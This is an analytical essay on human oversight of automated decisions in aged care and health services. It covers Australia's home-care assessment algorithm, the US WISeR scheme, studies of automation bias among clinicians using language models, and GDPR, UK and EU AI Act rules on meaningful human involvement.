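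Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* raises the further problem that errors in the 11 scales compound when assessors use them together. If each scale were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people (0.95¹¹). This exaggerates the problem, because few people need all 11 scales and many errors are too small to change the level. Still, evidence that each scale works alone does not show that together they put people at the right level.

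### Complaints and reviews

By April 2026 the tool had attracted hundreds of complaints from families, assessors and advocacy groups, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests for the department to review a decision rose nearly sixfold. In one count of completed reviews, reviewers varied or set aside 132 of the 224 decisions they judged on the merits (59%) and affirmed the other 92.

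That high rate should worry anyone who thinks the first decision is usually good enough. But people who ask for a review are not typical, so it doesn't mean that the tool gets 59% of all classifications wrong. Suppose 100,000 people received a classification over the same period. The review figures could fit either 132 wrong classifications (about 0.13%), if everyone who did not ask for a review was at the right level, or 59,000, if the others were wrong as often as the reviewed cases.

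The low figure is open to doubt. Asking for a review takes energy, an understanding of the system and often a relative who will write the letter, so the people with the greatest needs may be the least likely to ask. A woman with dementia who lives alone may not know that her level is too low. People whose level is too high have no reason to complain, so the reviews provide almost no information about errors in that direction.

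A changed decision does not always mean that the algorithm failed. The assessor may have recorded something wrongly, or the person may have become frailer since the interview. An affirmed decision is just as ambiguous. If a reviewer has to apply the same rules as the delegate, she must affirm a level that follows from correct answers, even if she thinks it is far too low. The 92 affirmed decisions may therefore include some of the cases that most concern critics.

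To find the real error rate, the department could draw a random sample of people and send each of them a second, experienced assessor who does not know the algorithm's result. A sample of 400 would give the share of disagreements to within about five percentage points. A panel would have to review the disagreements, because some would be the second assessor's mistakes. The study would cost little compared with the tens of thousands of dollars a year that the programme spends on many of its clients.

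The tool's effects are also hard to separate from those of the programme around it. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) finds that the programme's settings are too often speeding up older people's decline. It lists flaws in the tool among the causes, along with long waits for assessments and services, rising prices, and client fees that people may be unable to afford even if the tool classifies them perfectly.

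### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian government agencies, explains in *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) why agencies need to be willing to check automated decisions. The paper grew out of one man's complaint and came out in September 2025, two months before assessors lost the power to correct the IAT's home-care levels.

The Ombudsman began investigating complaints about the tool in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight, transparency and review essential to protecting older people. HelloCare objected at the time that the Ombudsman was investigating the complaints and not the algorithm.

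The report appeared on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result they considered clinically inappropriate. The public could not tell how answers led to results, and the Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box".

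The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that raised unlawful debts against people on welfare. The first was that people affected by automated decisions should be able to seek review and get an explanation in plain language, and that the public should be able to see the rules and algorithms. The second was that a body should monitor and audit such decisions.

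The Ombudsman criticised how the department runs the system, but did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or how often people got a wrong one. The criticism would stand even if nearly every classification were right, but the investigation provides no evidence that they are. The Ombudsman also pointed out that the trials and consultations cited in the tool's defence concerned earlier versions of it, under earlier legislation.

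The classification algorithm is a set of fixed rules, but it was a "black box" to outsiders because they did not have those rules. The department published information about it on 6 October, three weeks before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce results. Reproducibility is the right test, because it would let the widow's daughter enter her mother's answers, find out which one kept her mother at level 3, and check whether that answer was true.

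A lawsuit in Arkansas showed how much such checks can uncover. In 2016 the state's Medicaid programme, which pays for care for people on low incomes, began using a rules-based algorithm instead of nurses' judgement to set patients' hours of home help. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her hours cut from 56 a week to 32, although she was no less disabled than before. She and other patients sued with the help of Legal Aid of Arkansas. The lawsuit revealed errors in the software, and one of them, in how it handled cerebral palsy, affected hundreds of people. In 2018 a judge struck down the rule because the state had not given the public proper notice of it. Like the Ombudsman, the judge ruled on how officials had introduced the system, not on how many hours each patient needed.

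The errors in Arkansas were in fixed rules that a person could check by hand, yet no one noticed them until patients had lawyers. Someone outside the agency can find such errors only if they have the rules and a reason to check them.

### Consistency and a limited budget

The department's main argument for the algorithm is that funding is limited and that standard rules share it out consistently and fairly. The tool's critics usually take this argument less seriously than they should. If assessors disagree anywhere near as much as NHS 111 clinicians do, the widow's funding could depend heavily on which assessor visits her.

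Overrides would probably also raise levels more often than they lowered them, because an assessor meets the widow but not the people whose places the extra money would have paid for. When Support at Home began, level 3 was worth about A$22,000 a year and level 4 about A$30,000, so moving three people from level 3 to level 4 would cost roughly as much as one new place at level 3. The government is paying for many more places, with 83,000 added in 2025–26 and another 32,000 announced for this financial year (Aged Care Insite, 2026), but every unplanned increase in a level still leaves less money for people who are waiting.

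However, consistency is only worth having if the rules are reasonably accurate. Rules that give too little weight to depression will underfund every depressed person in the country by the same amount, whereas a careless assessor underfunds only her own clients. The tool also standardises only the last step, so two assessors may still ask different questions, believe different answers and record different needs, which the algorithm will turn into different levels.

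A limited budget is a reason to control overrides, but not enough reason to ban them. The department could require written reasons and a second signature, and publish how often each organisation overrides the tool and in which direction. If assessors in one region raised levels five times as often as those elsewhere, the department could find out whether they were too generous or the rules suited the region badly. A ban on overrides saves money both on people who need more than the rules allow and on people who don't, and the department cannot tell how much it saves on each group.

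Parliament has argued about this for most of 2026. The opposition Coalition introduced a bill whose title gave its aim as restoring "human override" to needs assessments, and the Senate passed it. In August, the Labor government moved to shut down debate in the House of Representatives, and the bill stalled.

The government has offered narrower remedies, including an escalation pathway for complex cases. HelloCare dismissed the pathway in June as a modest administrative fix that did not restore human judgement. The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to its escalation process. Australian ombudsmen can only recommend changes.

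A new review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027. Its effect will depend on what counts as exceptional. If the widow qualifies because the rules overlook something important about her, the route will work much like an override, but more slowly. If "exceptional" means rare, she may not qualify, because a fault in the rules is likely to affect thousands of people in the same way. An independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities is due to report to Parliament in the first half of 2027.

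### WISeR

The United States is testing a system that keeps a person in charge of refusals but pays contractors according to how much they save. The system, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run for six years. It applies to traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Traditional Medicare has seldom required prior authorisation, which is the insurer's approval before treatment.

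WISeR covers a short list of treatments that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Private contractors use AI to help compare each request with Medicare's existing coverage rules. Only a licensed clinician may refuse a request, a condition that several states have also imposed on private insurers. A doctor whose request is refused can submit it again with more evidence. Doctors can also skip prior authorisation, but the contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays, so they may not be paid for treatment they have already given.

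On paper, this protects patients much better than the Australian system, because the clinician may reject the AI's suggestion, while the Australian delegate may not reject the algorithm's result. But the contractors earn a share of the spending that their reviews avert, adjusted for measures of quality. If the share is 10%, a contractor earns $2,000 when its clinician refuses a $20,000 procedure and nothing when she approves it. She may be honest, but her employer, which earns more if she refuses, sets up the software, decides her workload and controls how she sees each case. A clinician could also satisfy the formal rule by signing refusals without reading them.

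The quality measures are meant to offset this incentive, but whether they do depends on how much money is attached to them. A contractor that lost 5% of its income for poor quality but gained 20% from stricter refusals would still have a financial reason to be strict.

Savings cannot show whether WISeR works, because refusing an operation saves the same amount whether or not the patient needed it. The share of refusals that contractors reverse when doctors try again leaves out everyone who gave up, as the Australian review figures do. A fair test would have independent clinicians examine a random sample of refusals without knowing the contractor's decision, then follow the refused patients to see whether they got worse, paid for the treatment themselves or did well without it. It would also measure delays, because a patient approved on the third attempt counts as approved even if he spent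 two months in pain.

### Approving and refusing

Under WISeR's safeguard, software may help to approve care, but only a clinician may refuse it. This makes sense for a knee operation, where a wrong approval mostly wastes money but a wrong refusal leaves someone in pain. The type of software matters less than whether people can review and correct its decisions. Fixed rules that nobody may correct can do more damage than a learned model whose refusals all go to an independent clinician.

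The rule is harder to apply to home care, because an approval at any funding level is also partly a refusal. At Level 3, the widow receives A$22,000 a year, which is A$8,000 less than her assessor thinks she needs. Her letter mentions only the A$22,000, so nothing marks the case as a refusal that a person should examine.

Australia could solve this by having each assessor record the level she thinks is right before she sees the algorithm's result. If the algorithm's level is lower, the case would count as a refusal and go to a second clinician with the power to change the level. The second clinician would not have met the widow and would see many such cases, which should make her less inclined to be generous than the assessor.

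The workload looks manageable. If the algorithm's level were lower in 5% of 200,000 assessments a year, the second clinicians would review 10,000 cases, or about 40 per working day nationwide. If they raised half of those by one level, at around A$8,000 each, the cost would be about A$40 million a year. The government might decide that the money would do more good funding new places, but it would be making that choice openly.

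The recorded levels would also give the department a second opinion on everyone, whereas the reviews cover only people who complain. If assessors across the country kept choosing a higher level than the algorithm's for people with depression, the department would know which rule to examine first.

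## Whether human review changes the outcome

A second clinician can protect people from a wrong home-care level only if she notices the error. Health services also rely on the nurse who confirms a triage proposal and the doctor who approves an assistant's letter to notice errors. Researchers have tested this ability by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice and measuring how much worse they do.

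### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Researchers first noticed automation bias, or undue trust in a system's output, in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. It can cause two kinds of mistake. A nurse may book a routine appointment because the assistant proposed one, even though the patient's message describes an emergency. Or she may never open the message because the assistant did not flag it.

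The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but not nearly enough, as the share that very experienced radiologists rated correctly still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

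Errors from a language model can also mislead doctors who have been trained to evaluate its output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did. One group received unaltered recommendations, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Since half of the second group's recommendations were sound, the loss on the flawed cases was probably about twice as large.

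The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether the misled physicians would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that suggests they would have. In that study, wrong advice made people less accurate than they were unaided.

Showing physicians the evidence behind an assistant's answer can make them more likely to accept a wrong one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then could revise their answers after seeing one from an assistant called CORA, along with the sources it cited. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When CORA was wrong and a physician had been right, the physician kept the correct answer in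 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, but the gap is very large. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also found that showing physicians a model's reasoning did not reduce the influence of its misleading answers.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), wrong AI suggestions misled doctors much less than members of the public, though the two groups did different tasks. The 153 primary care physicians had to name skin conditions from photographs. Wrong suggestions barely changed their accuracy, but they were right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so they had few correct answers to lose. The 623 members of the public had the easier task of telling melanoma, a skin cancer, from a harmless mole. Their accuracy fell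 by 21 points when the AI was wrong and a language model explained its answer. A service should therefore not count on patients to catch an assistant's mistakes.

None of these results gives a rate that a service can apply to its own staff. The physicians in the Pakistani trial saw errors in half their cases, which might have made them suspicious, whereas a nurse who has just seen 200 good proposals may hardly look at the next one. But she can also phone the patient, which could help her catch errors.

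### The error rate after review

Catching errors is only half of a reviewer's effect on the results, because she can also change a correct output into a wrong one. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they spoil. After review, *e*(1 − *d*) of the outputs are still wrong because the reviewer missed the error, and (1 − *e*)*f* are newly wrong because of her. The total is:

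error rate after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose reviewers correct 40% of errors and spoil 2% of correct outputs. The table follows 1,000 outputs from systems of different quality.

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Corrected | Newly created | Errors after review | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 16 | 136 | 13.6% |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 | 4.9% |
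| 2% | 20 | 8 | about 20 | about 32 | about 3.2% |

The same reviewers remove a third of the poor system's errors, make almost no difference to the better one, and increase the best system's errors by more than half. They are equally careful each time, but a more accurate system gives them fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs that they might change wrongly. Review lowers the error rate only if *e* is greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*), which in this example is about 4.8%.

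The dermatology study shows that this can happen with real doctors. From the counts Chanda and colleagues report, CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, or 12.5%. The physicians gave the right answer in 31 of those 92, so *d* was about 34%. They gave the wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, so *f* was about 10%. Their final error rate was 17.4%. They did much better with CORA than alone, but accepting all of its answers would have been better still. With these values of *d* and *f*, the physicians would have improved on CORA only if it had been wrong more than about 24% of the time.

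Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) similarly found, in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, that 50 physicians gained no significant benefit from access to a language model, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In the test of Google's g-AMIE, physicians' edits worsened more diagnoses than they improved.

The formula assumes that someone reviews every output, that each output is either right or wrong, and that *d* and *f* stay the same whatever the system's error rate. The last assumption is doubtful. A more accurate system makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its remaining errors may be harder to spot, and *d* would then fall as *e* does. People and software can also be wrong about the same cases. In 44 decisions in the CORA study, the physician's first answer and CORA's were both wrong, and none of the physicians' final answers in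 those cases was right.

The formula also counts all errors equally, which matters more for triage. Suppose the 20 errors in the last row of the table are all missed emergencies, and the reviewer's 20 new errors are all unnecessary trips to hospital. If a missed emergency counts as 10 units of harm and an unnecessary trip as 1, review reduces the total harm from 200 units to about 140, even though it raises the number of errors. If the new errors are also missed emergencies, the harm rises to about 316. The NHS 111 figures make this second case a serious possibility, because the clinicians there rated many very sick callers as less urgent than the script had.

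Having a person check every output of a very accurate system is not a safe default, because the checks can add more errors than they remove. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested a system whose predictions were wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. Pathologists who used it lost accuracy in 32 readings, and only 12 of these met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Automation bias did little damage because there were few errors to adopt. But reviewers who corrected 40% of such a system's errors would lower its error rate only if they made fewer than one in 100 of its correct outputs wrong.

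Reviewing only the doubtful cases can work better than reviewing everything. If a system has a 2% error rate and a tenth of its outputs contain half of its errors, the error rate within that tenth is 10%. With *d* and *f* as before, reviewing only that tenth cuts the overall error rate from 2% to about 1.8%, whereas reviewing everything raises it to 3.2%. This depends on knowing which outputs are more likely to be wrong. Disagreement between two models is one possible signal, but Zhou and Li found that agreement between models is not dependable for urgent cases.

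### Review in name only

A reviewer who approves everything unread has a *d* and an *f* of zero, so the error rate after review is the same as the system's own. A well-documented example predates today's assistants. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported how Cigna, an American health insurer, refused payment for certain tests and procedures. Software checked each claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If the diagnosis was not on the list, company doctors signed the refusals, often in batches and without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

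Cigna replied that the system only checked billing codes for common, cheap procedures, and that patients had already received the treatment. Some of those patients still had to pay for it.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that we should expect such failures from policies that require human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 of these policies and finds two problems. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, since they defer to bad advice, override good advice and judge the quality of an algorithm poorly. Second, the policies reassure everyone, so agencies adopt algorithms they could not otherwise justify, and the blame for mistakes falls on front-line workers rather than on whoever chose the software.

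Before an agency uses an algorithm for a decision, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The medical trials support only part of this critique. The doctors corrected a third of CORA's errors, and with a worse system they would have prevented a lot of harm. But Green's demand for evidence follows from the formula, because a service that cites human review as a safeguard without having measured *d* and *f* does not know whether its reviewers reduce errors or add to them.

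### Software that checks the clinician

A clinician can also decide first and have software look for mistakes. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult to do this. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. As an officer fills in the patient's record, a language model checks each stage and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but may reject the advice.

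*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult, which Penda had assigned at random within each clinic. Physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each belonged to. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer in about every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study, helped write it and selected the raters.

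*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial at the same clinics, which followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers in 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate slightly favoured the tool, but the difference could easily be due to chance. However, experts rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of officers with the tool more highly.

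Both results can be true, because most people who visit a clinic recover even if the treatment plan is mediocre. Given the trial, a large benefit to patients is unlikely, at least within two weeks, but a small one is possible.

This may be partly because officers often did not take the advice. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed only 19.5% and partly followed another 57.3%. The experts considered 71.6% of the officers' responses unjustified, but they were judging from records, which may have left out something the officer knew, such as what the patient could afford. Still, the usual problem at Penda was too little trust in good advice, the opposite of automation bias.

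Penda had this problem in the first study. In the opening month, officers who could see the alerts left almost as many red problems unresolved as colleagues whose alerts were hidden. The company then introduced coaching and told each officer how their "left in red" rate compared with their peers', after which the rate fell substantially. But Agweyu and colleagues report that 42 of the 1,000 alerts contained advice that was at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. An officer who rightly rejects such an alert gets a worse score, so a service that copies this measure should exclude justified rejections to avoid training its staff in automation bias.

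### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers' ability to catch errors can also change over time. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI in late 2021. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and the AI marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before its introduction and 22.4% of the 648 afterwards.

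The drop is alarming because all the doctors were experienced. However, the study was not randomised, and the patients or the workload may have differed between the two periods. Each period also lasted only a few months, too short to show whether the doctors' skill would keep declining or recover with practice.

If something similar happens to triage nurses, a review process that works at launch can stop working without anyone changing it. If the system is wrong 5% of the time and *f* is 2%, a fall in *d* from 40% to 30% would raise the error rate after review from 4.9% to 5.4%, which is higher than the 5% without review. The nurses would also be less able to take over when the software fails.

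Results at Penda were more encouraging, with the share of visits in which the first signal was red falling from 45% to 35% among officers who used AI Consult. Korom and colleagues think that the officers learned to avoid mistakes before the tool flagged them, though they may partly have learned what to write to avoid a red signal. AI Consult comments on a decision the officer has already made, while the colonoscopy software marks a growth before the doctor has found it. That difference could explain why the officers seemed to improve and the doctors seemed to get worse, but two studies of such different work are not enough to establish this.

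### Before, soon after, or by sample

The timing of a review determines whom it can help. If a nurse checks an answer before the patient sees it, the errors she catches don't harm the patient. But the patient has to wait for her, and as the queue grows, she becomes more likely to approve answers without reading them.

The French health insurer Alan lets its assistant, Mo, answer members' medical questions first, and a doctor then rates each conversation within 15 minutes. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée and colleagues, 2024), written by the team that built Mo, reports a three-week trial in which doctors rated 95% of 298 complete conversations as good or excellent, leaving about 15 that were not. Members were slightly more satisfied than with the usual service, in which doctors wrote the answers. The trial was too small to show how many dangerous answers a doctor would catch, or whether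 the correction would reach the member in time.

If a nurse checks the assistant's advice fifteen minutes after it is sent, that is soon enough for most advice about a rash, but too late for a man wrongly told to rest after one side of his face has drooped, since he may be having a stroke. Checking the advice before it is sent is not always safer for him, because if the nurse's queue is two hours long, he waits two hours for any answer. Neither arrangement can replace fixed questions about danger signs, with an immediate instruction to call an ambulance if one is present.

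Auditing a sample of past cases comes too late to help those patients, but it can reveal a fault before it affects many others. Penda's staff audited 100 random cases from an early version of AI Consult and found no harmful advice in the 99 they could assess. The true rate of harmful advice could still be as high as about 3%. The later version produced more than 8,000 outputs a day, so a 3% rate would mean more than 240 harmful ones daily. A service that wants to rule out rare dangers needs a much larger sample, or one that includes more of the riskiest cases.

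| Timing of review | Protects this patient? | Main weakness | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patient sees the output | Yes, if the reviewer catches the error | Queues, which encourage approval without reading | Refusals, self-care advice that closes a request, changes to medication |
| Within minutes | Only if a correction arrives before the patient acts | The patient may have left the chat | Advice on minor problems that the patient can safely reverse |
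| Sampled audit | No | Misses rare errors | Explanations of terms, reminders, directions |

A live observer, as in the Boston study by Brodeur and colleagues, avoids most of these weaknesses but costs too much for routine use. Most services will need a mixture of review methods. Even if a nurse approves every self-care result in advance, someone should audit a sample of her approvals.

### Making reviewers better

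The most popular proposal is to ask the nurse for her own rating before she sees the assistant's, but the evidence for it is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's answer and a language model's explanation before forming their own view. However, the order made no significant difference to the physicians' final accuracy. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the same research by the lead author's department, concludes that catching AI's errors depends on thinking for oneself first.

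Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found an advantage in the opposite order, with the AI going first. Their 70 clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% if they gave their own view before consulting the AI, and 85% if the AI went first. The gap between 82% and 85% could be chance, but the AI-first group did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps, by 8.9 points. The AI scored 87% on its own, so deferring to it usually helped. Its answers also seemed to depend on what the clinician had already written. In a sample of cases where the clinician went first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

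A service that records the nurse's view first should therefore hide it from the assistant as well. The two ratings are then independent, so a disagreement is informative. If both are "routine", the booking can go ahead, and if they differ, a second nurse can read the message. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes a related case for combining independent human and AI judgements instead of showing people advice. But the nurse has to read every message properly, so the assistant saves her little time. A service could reserve this method for complaints where mistakes are most dangerous, such as breathlessness and chest pain.

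Warnings about individual answers can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of them deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each answer, based on ratings by three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. But a green light on a wrong answer could make a doctor less wary, as a supportive-looking citation did in the CORA study. Models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes, so a service should check how often the lights are wrong before showing them to staff.

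The service can measure *d* directly by adding invented requests with deliberately wrong proposals, which can show whether the nurse or the assistant controls the outcome. It should also plant correct proposals that look surprising, to see whether reviewers overrule the software too readily and to estimate *f* for difficult cases. A hundred planted errors would measure a *d* of 40% to within about ten percentage points. Staff may also read more carefully if they know that some cases are tests, provided that managers use the results to fix the process and not to punish individuals.

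Human review doesn't work if the reviewer has no time. A nurse who needs three minutes to read a request properly can review 20 an hour, so 400 requests a day require 20 hours of nursing time. A service with only five hours available should decide in advance which 100 requests she reads, rather than have her rush through all 400. The software should hold back any output that requires her approval until she has opened the patient's original message. Few triage nurses ever find out what happened to the patients whose ratings they changed, and telling them would help them learn which of their corrections were right.

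## What the law reserves for people

A service with five hours of nursing time for 400 requests might have a nurse read 100 and let software decide the other 300. Whether this is lawful depends on where the service operates. Under European and British data protection law, the main issue is whether a person took a real part in the decision. Under the EU's AI Act, it is the software's purpose, and in several American states, it is whether the request is approved or denied.

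### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Even under these exceptions, automated decisions may use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

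In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a person sign them off. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after seeing SCHUFA's score, and the agency would not fully explain how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from either of them, because the agency would not have owed one and the bank did not know how the score was calculated.

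The same reasoning should cover a supplier's urgency rating that nurses nearly always follow. The judgment does not define "strongly", and it concerned two separate companies, so a hospital that runs its own software could argue that its case is different. But if the hospital has tested its nurses by putting wrong ratings in the queue and found that they accept most of them, it has rather good evidence that they rely strongly on the software.

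### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since rewritten the rules on automated decision-making. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. The new provisions have applied since 5 February 2026.

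Health data is the main exception to the new permission. Under the amended text, *Rights of the data subject*, an organisation may not use health data to make a significant decision by automated means alone unless it meets one of two conditions. Either the person has explicitly consented to all the processing, or the decision serves a substantial public interest and is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Almost every message to a triage assistant contains health data, so the relaxation changes little for the NHS.

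A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, proposed criteria for meaningful involvement in March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists what the person should do: review the decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits, and have the authority to change the result. This applies to every decision, so ad hoc spot checks are not enough. On that reading, the 100 requests the nurse reads have human involvement and the 300 she does not read have none. If a practice lets proposals take effect after 30 minutes, the requests she does not reach in that time also have none.

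The ICO's draft also says that designing a system does not count as involvement in its later decisions, so a health service cannot count a committee that approves the triage rules in place of a nurse. Typing in the data does not count either if the system then decides, which comes close to describing the work of an NHS 111 adviser with a script.

The ICO treats an evaluation of personal information as a decision, so a triage tool that applies hundreds of rules about a patient's symptoms is probably making decisions. Its supplier might argue otherwise, because the ICO also says that software may not be making a decision if it only applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts.

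A service could ask patients for explicit consent instead, but patients who can't get through to the practice by phone arguably have no real choice about giving it.

Where fully automated decisions are lawful, the organisation must tell people about them and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Of these duties, telling people matters most for the breathless man whose request the assistant closed, because he cannot contest a decision he does not know about.

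Ministers can change what counts as meaningful involvement through regulations that Parliament must approve. The ICO acknowledges in a draft impact assessment (2026) that practice also varies. Public bodies also have legal duties beyond Article 22 and its successors. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report from an organisation that supports London's councils on technology, points out that duties of human review and transparency often apply to decisions that are only partly automated.

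### The EU's high-risk list

The AI Act regulates software by its purpose, even if a person makes every decision. Annex III lists "high-risk" uses, and two of them concern health services. The first is evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public services, including healthcare, or granting, reducing or withdrawing those services. The second is classifying emergency calls, dispatching help and triaging emergency patients.

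The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret eligibility to include how much of a service a person gets. The table shows how the draft and the Commission's companion page, *Essential Services*, treat some tasks an assistant might do.

| Task | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Deciding who gets limited home-care hours first | High-risk |
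| Ranking patients in an emergency department | High-risk |
| Judging urgency in a mental health crisis chat | High-risk |
| Answering a case handler's legal questions about one person's claim | High-risk |
| Summarising medical reports that the case handler must also review | Exempt |
| Translating applications | Exempt |
| Scheduling medical appointments | Outside the emergency category |

Adding a clinician's review does not take a system off the high-risk list, as Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains. The draft treats review as a requirement the Act places on high-risk systems, so meeting it does not change a system's classification. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission may change them after the consultation that closed in July.

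The draft should change at least its exemption for translation, which it justifies on the grounds that translation is "not decisive" for whether someone qualifies. An error like the one that turned a woman's chest discomfort into anxiety in English could affect that decision. The exemption for summaries is safer because it rests on the assumption that the case handler also checks the reports.

Ordinary GP triage does not clearly fall into these categories. Most of it is not emergency triage, and telling someone to see a pharmacist is not obviously a decision about eligibility. But the draft treats a system as high-risk if it ranks applications in a way that affects when people receive a public benefit, which is close to what a triage tool does when appointments are scarce. Many such tools will also come under the Act as medical devices.

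Another gap is that the Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so these duties might not apply at all to a tool like Australia's home-care algorithm. The boundary is unclear, because an annex added in 2026 lists expert systems, which also work from written knowledge, among the types of AI that independent inspectors may assess.

### Oversight without a human decision

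The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the supplier of a listed system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also tell people when the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

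These provisions require that a person be able to step in, but not that a person make the decision. The British rule requires more for health data. A hospital might satisfy Article 14 with an override button that staff have no time to use, but if it gave one nurse 400 requests, it would struggle to show that it had supported her as Article 26 requires.

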